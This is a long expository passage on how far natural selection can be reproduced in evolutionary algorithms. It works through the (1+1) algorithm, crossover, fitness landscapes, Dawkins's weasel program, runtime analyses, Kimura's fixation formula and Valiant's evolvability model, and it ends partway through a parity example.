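# How far the simple mechanisms of natural selection can be reproduced in artificial optimisation

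## Variation, selection and inheritance, and how they become a program

Natural selection is the process by which features that help organisms reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and biologists use it to explain why living things look designed. Darwin argued that the eye could have begun as a light-sensitive patch and improved through many small changes, each of which spread because the organisms that had it left more offspring. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have written the same process as software, in a field called evolutionary computation. Their programs, called evolutionary algorithms, produce a set of candidate solutions to a problem, score them, keep the better ones, alter those, and repeat.

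### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the best-known statement of the conditions for natural selection, reducing Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ; individuals with different features survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. These principles do not require DNA, cells or sex. Lewontin pointed out that they do not require competition either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, that strain takes a growing share of the population.

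His most striking example uses RNA molecules instead of organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The enzyme sometimes makes mistakes, and some of the miscopied molecules copy faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA grows more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes.

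Lewontin's wording has a known fault, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith shows with a simple case. Tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, height is heritable, and in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. The population still grows taller, although offspring inherit their parents' height and not their fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, therefore defines the process as change in a population due to variation in its members' characteristics that causes different rates of reproduction and is inherited. If tall individuals leave more offspring by luck, the average height also rises, but biologists call that genetic drift because height did not cause the difference. Inheritance can be quite loose, since offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents'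 generation.

Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random. A population whose mutations are biased towards improvement can still evolve by natural selection, although selection then explains less of the result. Some writers disagree and make randomness one of the conditions, as Lewontin did in a later paper with Joseph Fracchia. The disagreement matters in practice when engineers choose where the mutations come from.

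Meeting the conditions does not guarantee complexity, or even change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that satisfy Lewontin's principles but remain at a stable mixture of types. Evolving an eye from a light-sensitive patch takes cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over many generations, each starting from the variants selected in the previous one.

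A computer program can meet the conditions for evolution as well as a molecule can. In Avida, a research platform, short programs called digital organisms copy themselves instruction by instruction into new memory, with occasional errors, while competing for memory and processor time. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) lists replication, heritable variation and differential fitness as the requirements for evolution, and Avida has all three.

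### The smallest evolutionary algorithm

Most evolutionary algorithms are simpler than Avida, because the candidates do not copy themselves. The main program copies them. The smallest version in common use is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which gets its name, as Friedrich, Kötzing and Sutton explain in *Heuristic Optimization*, from keeping one solution and comparing it with one new one. Here it is for candidates that are strings of *n* bits, following Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*:

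```
1  choose a string x of n bits at random
2  repeat
3      y = a copy of x, each bit flipped with probability 1/n
4      if f(y) ≥ f(x), put y in the place of x
5  until stop
```

Line 3 supplies inheritance, since *y* starts as a copy of *x*, and variation, since some bits may flip. The rate 1/*n* gives one flip per copy on average. With six bits, about a third of copies are unchanged, 40% have one flip, and about a quarter have two or more. Line 4 supplies selection, and its "≥" also lets the program move to an equally good candidate.

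The letter *f* stands for the fitness function, the rule that scores candidates. Theorists often use OneMax, which counts the 1s in the string. If *x* is 010110, it scores 3. A copy that reads 010010 scores 2 and is discarded, while one that reads 110110 scores 4 and becomes the new *x*. An engineer would replace OneMax with a practical measure, such as a simulation of how well an antenna works. The code or test that computes the score in practice is called the evaluator.

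### A population with recombination

A genetic algorithm keeps many candidates at once and adds recombination, or crossover, in which two parents each contribute part of a child. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, gives the usual loop: create a random population, score each candidate, select some, apply mutation and crossover to those selected, and return to the scoring step.

One generation is easy to run by hand. The starting strings 110100, 010111, 000010 and 100000 score 3, 4, 1 and 1 on OneMax, an average of 2.25. Selection keeps the best two, as a cattle breeder might. Crossing these survivors twice, each time cutting both strings at the same place and swapping the tails, produces four children. Each bit of each child then has a one in twelve chance of flipping, so on average two of the 24 bits flip. This example assumes that two do.

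| Parents cut after | Child after crossing | Child after mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit 2 | 110111 | 110111 | 5 |
| bit 2 | 010100 | 010100 | 2 |
| bit 5 | 110101 | 111101 (bit 3 flips) | 5 |
| bit 5 | 010110 | 010010 (bit 4 flips) | 2 |

The average is now 3.5 and the best score is 5, even though half the children are worse than both parents. None of the four original strings had a 1 in third place, so crossover alone could not have put one there, and a mutation was needed. In the next generation, crossing the two best strings after bit 3 can produce 111111, the maximum. Crossover can also make use of a mutation that brings no benefit when it first appears, by later joining it to a partner with which it is an improvement. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* attributes much of the advantage of crossover to this effect.

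### Landscapes, peaks and representation

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 to picture this kind of search. It is a map of every possible candidate, with candidates one mutation apart next to each other and the height of the ground representing fitness. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) defines a local peak as a candidate fitter than all those one mutation away. A population that moves uphill by single mutations stops there, even if there is higher ground elsewhere.

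OneMax has only one peak. There are 720 shortest routes from 000000 to 111111, one for each order in which the six bits can flip, and every one goes uphill at each step. Real problems are rarely this easy, and part of the difficulty comes from the representation, which is the way a design is encoded in the thing that mutates.

Suppose a machine has a dial with eight settings. Output rises steadily up to setting 4 and then falls, so anyone who turns the dial one notch at a time will find the best setting. But an evolutionary algorithm flips bits, so somebody has to assign a string of bits to each setting. The table shows two ways to do this. One is ordinary binary, and the other is Gray code, in which successive numbers always differ by one bit.

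| Setting | Output | Binary | Gray code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 2 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 4 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 6 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 7 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 0 | 111 | 100 |

In binary, setting 3 is 011. Its neighbours 111, 001 and 010 (settings 7, 1 and 2) are all worse, so setting 3 is a local peak, and a program that flips one bit at a time will never leave it. The (1+1) algorithm can leave because it sometimes flips several bits, but to reach setting 4, which is 100, it must flip all three at once, which happens once in 27 tries on average. In Gray code, setting 3 of the same machine is 010 and setting 4 is 110, so a single flip is enough. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, warn that a binary coding can add peaks that the original problem did not have.

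The trap arises because two changes that each raise output alone can lower it when combined. From 001 in the binary column, which has an output of 2, flipping the first bit raises output to 5 and flipping the second raises it to 6, but flipping both drops it to 0. Geneticists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that a landscape without neutral mutations can have several peaks only if reciprocal sign epistasis occurs somewhere in it. However, a landscape can be full of such pairs and still have only one peak.

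Living things have local peaks too. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) compared 32 genotypes of the mould *Aspergillus niger*, each with its five one-mutation neighbours, in two sets of data. After a correction for multiple tests, one set still showed a local peak besides the highest one, and the other showed only the highest. The map is very small, so these measurements are modest evidence.

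### How the method arose

Alan Turing proposed evolving a learning machine in 1950, and over the next decade or so several researchers, among them Nils Barricelli, George Box and Hans Bremermann, independently tried out evolutionary methods. In 1958 Richard Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by variation and selection, but the process kept stagnating because the programs were represented in a way that didn't suit it. Michael Conrad later explained that a slight change to a program tends to change its behaviour radically, which leaves few ways to improve it gradually.

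The traditions that lasted differed mainly in what they mutated. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that turn one sequence of symbols into another, and scored them on how well they predicted the next symbol. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel worked on engineering problems, mutating lists of real numbers by adding small random amounts. John Holland at the University of Michigan used bit strings and relied heavily on recombination. He wanted a general model of adaptation, though most people used his genetic algorithm for optimisation. Around 1990, John Koza built on Holland's work to develop genetic programming, which represents programs as trees and swaps branches between them, so candidates can grow in size. These groups mostly worked apart until the 1990s, when they merged into one field.

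According to *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026), the field has aimed from early on both to build good optimisers and to simulate evolution faithfully. The first aim has dominated. Engineers had little reason to keep the biology where it got in their way, and the algorithms differ from nature in ways that affect what we can conclude from them.

### What the program leaves out

The largest difference between natural selection and an evolutionary algorithm is the fitness function. In nature, an organism's fitness is its reproductive success. In an evolutionary algorithm, someone writes a function that scores each candidate, and the program allocates offspring according to the score. *Genesis* (2026), which presents a platform for evolution without a scoring rule, notes that almost every algorithm in the field assumes one. Altenberg notes that the algorithm's population also cannot die out,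 because the program always refills it, whereas everything in biological evolution depends on the lineage surviving.

A written fitness function also tends to stay fixed. Much of a real organism's environment consists of predators, competitors and mates, which also evolve, so the traits that make an organism fit change as its population adapts. Lewontin thought that selection that depends on the population's make-up "may even be the rule." Some programs imitate this by letting candidates evolve against each other, and ASU News' *Cyber-evolution* (2021) mentions uses in game playing and robot navigation.

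In nature, the representation itself evolved. A cell's genome encodes much of the machinery that copies and mutates it, so selection can act on how variation arises. In artificial optimisation, a programmer chooses the representation, such as binary or Gray code, and writes the data structure, the mutation step and the evaluator as separate pieces of code.

Selection in nature is also much noisier than line 4 of the program. Paixão and colleagues model a population of *N* individuals in which mutations are so rare that each one spreads or vanishes before the next arrives. In place of "keep the copy if it is at least as good", they use a formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived for the probability that a new mutant takes over:

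*p* = (1 − e^(−2βΔf)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔf))

Here Δf is the mutant's fitness minus that of the current type, and β is the strength of selection. In a population of 100, a mutant with a small advantage (βΔf = 0.01) has a 2.3% chance of taking over. The chance is 1% for a mutant with no advantage and 0.3% for one with an equal disadvantage. The (1+1) algorithm would always keep the first two mutants and never the third. Designers can also use operators that do not exist in nature, such as crossover between more than two parents (Eiben, Haasdijk and Kernbach, 2012, *Embodied Artificial Evolution*).

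Some of these differences favour the designer and others favour nature. A designer who keeps every improvement wastes fewer trials than nature did, but has to know what to reward and may pick a representation in which useful changes are hard to reach. It is therefore an open question whether variation, selection and inheritance are enough to build complex designs in a computer, or whether nature's results depended on something the short program lacks.

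Even if these mechanisms do suffice, how fast a designer could run them is still a question. Nature had the advantage of numbers. Altenberg estimates that one kind of ocean bacterium, *Prochlorococcus marinus*, produces some 3 × 10²⁷ mutations a day. Even fast artificial evolution might be a poor guide for people who build AI, because they mostly train their systems by gradient descent. This method computes how each parameter affects the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. How good a guide evolution is depends partly on how much it has in common with gradient descent.

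## How many trials cumulative selection needs

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a monkey at a typewriter to answer the common objection that random mutation had too little time to produce anything as complicated as an eye. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar can produce 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, phrases of 28 characters, and a monkey typing at random would need about that many attempts to produce METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) point out in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* that if the typing stops at each position as soon as the right character appears, each character takes 27 keystrokes on average. The whole phrase then takes about 28 × 27, or 756, keystrokes.

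Dawkins's own program copied a random phrase many times with occasional errors, picked the copy closest to the target, and started again from that copy. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (Noble and Noble, 2017) describes the program as holding each correct letter fixed, but the passage it quotes from Dawkins contains no such rule. The paper also gives 43 generations for a run, which doesn't fit its description. If correct letters were held fixed and every wrong letter were retyped at random once per round, a run would take about 104 rounds on average and have roughly a 0.2% chance of finishing within 43. Dawkins's program was faster because it could choose among many copies in each generation.

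Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, worked out the typist's problem for a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*. In each round the typist retypes the wrong letters and then hears which ones are now right. A single letter comes right within *r* rounds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*r*, and all of them do with that probability raised to the power *L*. The mean number of rounds is then very nearly

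(ln *L* + 0.577) / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + 1/2

or about *K* log *L* when both numbers are large. Guessing the whole word afresh each time takes *K*^*L* rounds.

Wilf and Ewens apply this to a species in which each of 20,000 genes can be improved. They estimate that a population with a million births a year gets about 250 new mutations per gene per year, and guess that one in 10,000 is an improvement, so each gene has one chance in 40 of improving in a given year. Getting all the improvements in the same year would take 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, a number with about 32,000 digits. In their example, though, a better gene for the eye does not disappear when a better gene for the liver arrives. If the species keeps each improvement in this way, the formula gives 414 rounds. They quote 390, which leaves out the constants.

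Wilf and Ewens's calculation refutes the claim that the number of trials must be exponential, but it does not estimate how long evolution took. Four centuries is implausibly short for a species to replace 20,000 genes. The calculation allows no time for favourable mutations to spread, and Wilf and Ewens concede that chance eliminates many before they can. It also assumes that each gene can improve regardless of the others.

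### Known targets and letters that count alone

Both calculations assume that the answer is known in advance. Dawkins raised this objection himself, writing that "Evolution has no long-term goal." Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, replies that the target phrase stands for the top of a fitness landscape with one peak. The exercise estimates how long it would take to reach something as unlikely as an eye from a light-sensitive membrane, and it does not require evolution to aim at eyes. The reply also applies to evolutionary algorithms. They need a score that rises as candidates improve, and an engineer can measure how well an antenna works without knowing the best design.

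A more serious assumption is that each correct letter raises the score as soon as it appears, whatever the other letters are. Arthur illustrates the problem with a word game. Turning HEAD into TAIL takes four changes if the intermediate strings can be non-words such as TEAD, TAAD and TAID. If every step has to be an English word, it can be done in five changes, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. For other pairs of words, the route may be very long or may not exist.

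Arthur then works out the worst case in which a route still exists, where letters count only in one fixed order. If *p* is the chance that a new letter is right, the typist needs *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) rounds. The table gives this figure for Dawkins's phrase, as well as figures for when letters count only in blocks. The block figures come from applying Wilf and Ewens's reasoning to blocks instead of letters.

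| What raises the score | Average rounds for the 28-character phrase |
|---|---|
| Any correct letter | 104 |
| The next letter in a fixed order | 729 |
| A complete pair of letters | about 2,400 |
| A complete block of seven letters | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Only the complete phrase | about 10⁴⁰ |

A strict order makes the search seven times longer, which hardly matters compared with how many letters have to be right together before any of them counts. The search grows exponentially with that number, but it stays manageable for small blocks. *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* deals with DNA words of six and eight letters, the size of the sites where proteins that control human genes attach. There are only 4,096 possible six-letter words and 65,536 possible eight-letter words.

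Large populations do little to help random search find long blocks. Arthur calculates that, with an alphabet of 26 letters, a billion random attempts can be expected to find a particular sequence of about six letters. A billion individuals making a billion attempts each could be expected to find one of twelve.

The typist also never loses a correct letter, whereas copying errors can undo earlier gains. Suppose the copier retypes each correct letter 5% of the time. About a quarter of the copies of a phrase with 27 correct letters will then keep them all, so a handful of copies per generation will usually preserve the phrase. If the rate is 50%, the chance that a copy keeps all 27 is about two in a hundred million. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the rate above which gains no longer accumulate.

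Something like the typist's rule operates in at least one place in nature. When immune cells adapt to a new infection, they mutate one region of their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal and leave the rest of the genome alone. Noble and Noble take this as evidence that organisms partly direct their own evolution, but they accept that the individual mutations are random and that the mechanism itself had to evolve.

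### Counting ones

The typist is told which letters are right, but an evolutionary algorithm usually gets only a total score. OneMax, which counts the 1s in a string of *n* bits, shows how much this limited feedback affects the (1+1) algorithm.

Suppose *i* of the bits are already 1. The algorithm improves if it flips one of the *n* − *i* zeros and leaves everything else alone. For any particular zero this has probability (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is at least 1/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. So the chance of an improvement is at least (*n* − *i*)/(*en*), and the average wait for one is at most *en*/(*n* − *i*) copies. Adding up the waits from *i* = 0 to *i* = *n* − 1 gives

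*en* (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≈ *en* (ln *n* + 0.577)

Computer scientists write this as O(*n* log *n*), meaning that the time grows no faster than some constant times *n* log *n*.

For *n* = 1,000 the sum is about 20,300 copies, or 18,500 if the search starts from a string with half its bits right. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length. The first improvement takes five or six copies at most, and the last takes up to 2,700. A typist who was told which bits were wrong would finish in about 11 rounds, but the search is quick enough without that information.

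The same reasoning covers harder scoring rules. A rule called LeadingOnes counts only the unbroken run of 1s at the start of the string, so one particular bit always has to flip next. Each wait is at most *en* copies and the total is at most *en*², or 2.7 million for *n* = 1,000. If the last *d* bits bring no benefit until all of them are right, the final wait alone is about *en*^*d* copies. For the same *n*, that is 2.7 billion when *d* is 3 and about 10³⁰ when *d* is 10.

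Theorists' main distinction is between polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the string's length, and exponential time, which multiplies by a constant factor each time the string grows by a fixed number of letters. An exponential search may be feasible for short strings, but it soon becomes impractical as they get longer.

### Populations that lose their gains

Natural populations can lose improvements that the (1+1) algorithm would keep, so Paixão and colleagues ran the analysis again, this time accepting each copy with Kimura's takeover probability. Biologists call this setting strong selection, weak mutation.

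On OneMax the outcome depends on how many times more likely a mutation that adds a 1 is to spread than one that removes a 1. By Kimura's formula, this ratio is *e*^(2(*N*−1)β), where *N* is the population size and β the strength of selection. When a string of 1,000 bits has a single 0 left, one possible mutation helps and 999 do harm, so the population can be expected to make the last step only if the ratio is more than about 999.

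With β = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, a beneficial mutation in a population of 200 is only 54 times as likely to spread to every individual as a harmful one. Gains and losses therefore balance when about 18 bits are still wrong, and the population hovers there. With 466 individuals the ratio is about 11,000, and the population reaches the optimum. Paixão and colleagues prove that the expected time is O((*n* log *n*)/β) if *N*β is at least ½ ln(11*n*), which here requires 466 individuals. If *N*β falls short of ½ ln *n*, here about 345 individuals, by any constant factor, the time becomes exponential. Even above the threshold, about 98% of improvements die out by chance at β = 0.01, so reaching the optimum takes about fifty times as many mutations as it would if the population kept every improvement.

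Engineers can run into the same problem. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Yao, 2018) studies a program that replaces its whole population in every generation and chooses parents by rank. The best candidate gets η copies on average, where η lies between 1 and 2, and each copy has χ flipped bits on average. With LeadingOnes as the score, selection favours long runs of 1s at the start of the string, but mutation breaks long runs more often than short ones. The leading candidates stall when the run reaches a fraction (ln η)/χ of the string, which is 41% for η = 1.5 and χ = 1.

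Lehre and Yao then construct a function whose best solutions lie near a particular point along the string. The program finds them in polynomial time if η and χ make it stall near that point, but a small change in either setting makes the time exponential. They also cite a proof that a population whose members reproduce in proportion to their scores cannot solve even OneMax in polynomial time. Such selection is very weak near the maximum score: a string with 991 ones gets only 0.1% more offspring than one with 990. Rescaling the scores fixes this. A designer can also store the best candidate found so far, as the (1+1) algorithm does, and nature has no equivalent.

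### When noisy selection wins

Kimura's rule sometimes beats the (1+1) algorithm. Cliff is one of two examples given by Paixão and colleagues. Its score counts 1s until *d* zeros are left, drops by *d* − ½, and then climbs again, so the string of all 1s scores half a point more than a string just before the drop. From there, the (1+1) algorithm has to flip the *d* remaining zeros together, which takes time proportional to *n*^*d*. A population under Kimura's rule can accept the lower score and then climb to the string of all 1s.

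The proof gives an advantage that grows roughly as (10/9)^*d*, but the time spent climbing back after failed attempts offsets some of it. Ignoring constants, at *n* = 1,000 the proven advantage appears only when *d* exceeds about 50, where both methods need something like 10¹⁵⁰ trials. The proof also uses a population size of about five.

The difference is much bigger on the Balance problem. In the first half of the string, each 1 in the unbroken run from the left adds *n* points, and a complete run solves the problem. In the second half, each 1 adds one point, but filling more than seven-eighths of that half with 1s leads into a trap that is very hard to leave. The (1+1) algorithm accepts every improvement, whatever its size, so it tends to fill the second half first, and its expected time is exponential in at least √*n*.

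Under Kimura's rule, large gains spread more often than small ones. With Paixão and colleagues' settings and *n* = 1,000, a gain of 1,000 points has a 6% chance of spreading, compared with 0.006% for a gain of one point. With high probability, the population therefore completes the first half in polynomial time, before it reaches the trap. Their formula gives about five million mutations at this length. Theorists designed Balance and Cliff to expose differences between algorithms, so neither is evidence about typical problems. Balance does show that natural selection's inefficiency in discarding most small improvements can be an advantage.

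### Searching without a slope

In most of these examples, selection can act immediately because some nearby string already scores higher. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* how long a population needs to discover a biological function it lacks. Their target is the set of DNA sequences of length *L* that differ from an ideal sequence in at most a fraction *c* of positions. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 0.1, this set contains about 10¹⁸ sequences. In the basic model, all sequences outside the target are equally fit, so the population drifts among them.

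Drift has a direction here, because there are more ways to spoil a sequence than to correct it. If *i* of the *L* letters are wrong, *i* single mutations correct a wrong letter and 3(*L* − *i*) spoil a right one. With half the letters wrong, harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones by three to one. The two balance when three-quarters of the letters are wrong, as they typically are in a random sequence. A population closer to the ideal sequence than that tends to drift away from it.

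If *c* is at least 3/4, the population finds the target after a number of mutations of the order of *L*². If *c* is smaller, the proofs in Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues' *Text S1* give an expected time of at least about

(6/(3 + 4*c*))^((3 − 4*c*)*L*/16)

This bound is very loose. For *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 1/2 it comes to only about 90,000. The group's numerical calculations, which they extrapolate from shorter sequences, give far larger figures:

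| Width of target, *c* | Discovery time, *L* = 100 | Discovery time, *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| 1/2 | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁵ |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters, and the group estimates that four billion years allow at most 10¹⁴ bacterial generations. Running many searches in parallel would not make success likely. A single search that needs 10⁶⁵ steps has about one chance in 10⁵¹ of succeeding within 10¹⁴, so 10²⁴ independent populations starting far from the target would have a combined chance of less than one in 10²⁶. Recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length *L*, according to earlier work that Chatterjee and colleagues cite. A thousandfold reduction would still leave 10⁶² steps.

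Having many targets is not enough either. If *m* targets are scattered at random, the expected time is still at least exp(2(3/4 − *c*)²*L*)/*m*. For *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 1/2, the expected time is more than 10¹⁵ steps even with 10³⁹ targets.

A fitness slope changes the result. If each corrected letter multiplies fitness by *r*, even in random sequences, the time becomes polynomial when *c*(1 + *r*^(*N*−1)/3) is at least 1. For *r* = 1.01 and a sequence of 1,000 letters, gains and losses balance at 528 wrong letters in a population of 100, but at fewer than one in a population of 1,000. Paixão and colleagues found the same effect on OneMax, where population size also determines whether selection can overcome the large number of harmful mutations.

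But the slope has to extend far enough from the target. If it begins only when half the letters are right, the population must first find it by drift, which takes about 10⁶⁵ steps however steep the slope is. These results therefore depend on how far a sequence can be from a working gene and still gain from getting closer. Chatterjee and colleagues justify the flat landscape by arguing that selection cannot act on sequences that perform a function too weakly. In another version, they flatten every region whose peaks are too low and count any slope that leads to a high enough peak as part of the target. Under that definition, all of OneMax is part of the target, so the exponential bound does not apply to it. How many real functions resemble the flat case is an empirical question. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability addresses which functions offer a usable slope, and experiments in Avida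 show what happens when experimenters remove the rewards for simpler functions.

### Restarting near the target

Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the exponential time, which they call the regeneration process. In this process, new starting sequences keep being produced, each only *k* mutations away from the target. The expected time for any one search is still exponential, because most searches move away from the target and can take extremely long to return. But at every step the right mutation has a probability of at least 1/(4*L*), so each search has a probability of at least (1/(4*L*))^*k* of going straight to the target in *k* steps. After *L*(4*L*)^*k* restarts, the chance that every search has failed to do so is at most *e*^(−*L*).

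For a gene of 1,000 letters, the search needs 4 million restarts if each begins one mutation away from the target, 6 × 10¹³ if three away, and 10²¹ if five away. These figures assume no help from selection, and the searches can run in parallel in different organisms. But the restarts have to begin very close to the target, so evolution must already have solved a similar problem.

Gene duplication is the group's main candidate for the source of restarts. After a gene is duplicated, one copy can mutate while the other keeps working, and duplications happen repeatedly. The group suggests a laboratory test in which researchers put *k* mutations into a gene for a known protein and count how many attempts it takes to recover the function. A designer can reproduce the mechanism with almost no effort, because a computer can store a working design and restart from it any number of times.

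Dividing the problem into parts also helps. Pavlogiannis (2014) notes in *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* that the time becomes polynomial if the sequence consists of about *L*/log *L* regions that evolve independently and stay fixed once they are right. A target of 1,000 DNA letters might then be split into a hundred blocks of ten, each with about a million possible versions. Dawkins's phrase is the extreme case, where each block is a single letter. Some functions may also be common enough to be found in random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an experiment in which David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a pool of random sequences, but they doubt that this could work for long sequences.

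### From sequences to organisms

All these models score the sequence directly, whereas selection in nature acts on what the sequence produces. Many sequences can produce the same thing. Noble and Noble point out that 80% of the gene deletions researchers have tried in yeast make no visible difference under laboratory conditions. A search for a function may therefore have far more acceptable results than a search for one particular sequence, and it can drift among equivalent sequences without losing the function. How much time this saves depends on where those sequences lie, as the results for scattered targets show.

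Mutations also produce some outcomes far more often than others. Martin and colleagues imagine a monkey typing computer programs at random instead of phrases. The monkey has almost no chance of directly typing a 1,000-character string that repeats "01", but it is vastly more likely to type a 21-character program that prints the string. They argue that development works similarly in organisms, making simple forms much easier to reach than the number of possible forms would suggest. RNA molecules 126 letters long have about 10¹² possible broad types of folded shape. In one comparison, all 68 types that occur in nature were among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

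The same bias can keep a population from the best design. Martin and colleagues tested this with biomorphs, branching figures that another of Dawkins's programs draws from nine numbers. They simulated populations that could evolve towards either of two improved figures, one fitter and the other more likely to arise by mutation. For a range of fitness values, the more likely figure took over first. Dawkins had met a related problem when he struggled to breed an insect-shaped biomorph for a second time. Short routes to it existed, but they were a tiny fraction of the routes he could have taken.

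## What selection can and cannot learn

Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules an algorithm can learn from examples in a feasible amount of time. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) applied it to natural selection by treating evolution as a learner with unusually poor feedback. As in OneMax, the feedback is only a total, because an organism's survival depends on all its responses together. Valiant asked which behaviours a population can acquire from such totals alone.

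### Evolution as a restricted learner

In Valiant's model an organism responds to *n* conditions, each of which is either present or absent. The conditions might be various proteins in a cell, and the response might be to make another protein or not. For every combination of conditions *x* there is a best response, given by an ideal function *f*. The organism follows some rule *r* of its own. If responses count as +1 or −1, and *D*(*x*) is the probability of meeting combination *x*, the organism's performance is

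Perf(*r*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

A rule that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

The representation fixes which rules an organism can carry. The mutation procedure can be any efficient randomised program that turns a rule into a limited number of variants. Selection then tests each variant on a sample of experiences. If some variants beat the current rule by at least a tolerance *t*, one of them replaces it. If none does, selection picks at random among the neutral variants, which are those that perform within *t* of the current rule.

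Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process almost certainly gets within ε of perfect performance for every function in the class and from every starting rule. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations may grow only polynomially in *n* and 1/ε. (Biologists also use "evolvability" for a genome's capacity to produce useful variants, which is a different idea.)

Valiant proved that simple conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. A conjunction is a rule such as "respond only if conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present". Mutations add a condition to the list, remove one, or swap one for another. If that example is the ideal function, evolution might go like this:

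| Conditions the rule requires | Share of wrong responses |
|---|---|
| none (always respond) | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/16 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

Condition 4 is irrelevant, but requiring it helps at first because the organism starts out responding far too often. Dropping it helps only once the other three conditions are in place. Every step in the table is an improvement, so selection can favour each one in turn.

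The number of generations in Valiant's proof grows only as *n* log(*n*/ε), but the proof uses about (*n*/ε)⁶ experiences to test each variant. For ten conditions and ε = 0.1, that is a trillion experiences per variant, ignoring constants. Evolution may need far fewer, but a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that a process is practical.

### Feldman's theorem

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries. A learner that uses statistical queries has no access to individual examples and receives only estimates of averages, accurate to within some tolerance τ. Correlational queries are the most restricted kind, and estimate only how well a proposed function *h* correlates with the target. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains the result and its background.

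One direction is easy, since measuring a variant's performance is a correlational query. The other requires mutations that carry out the learner's program. Feldman first reduces each query to a yes-or-no question about whether the correlation exceeds some threshold, then designs an evolutionary algorithm that answers such questions through selection.

The theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable mutation procedure exists, but the procedure may not resemble biology. In *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, Angelino and Kanade (2013) object that the rules it produces along the way can be arbitrarily complex circuits, whereas the circuits in cells are sparse. They describe a yeast network in which 157 regulatory proteins control 4,410 genes, and the average gene has about three regulators. They prove a narrower result that keeps the rules sparse. If the ideal function is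 a weighted sum of only *k* inputs, sparse sums can evolve towards it in a number of generations that does not depend on how many other inputs there are. The result requires a score based on squared error and a fairly smooth distribution of inputs.

### Why parity cannot evolve

A parity function gives 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1. With three bits there are eight parity functions, one for each choice of bits. Suppose the ideal function uses bits 1 and 3:

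| Input | Ideal: bits 1 and 3 | Bit 1 only | Bits 1 and 2 | All three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with ideal | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

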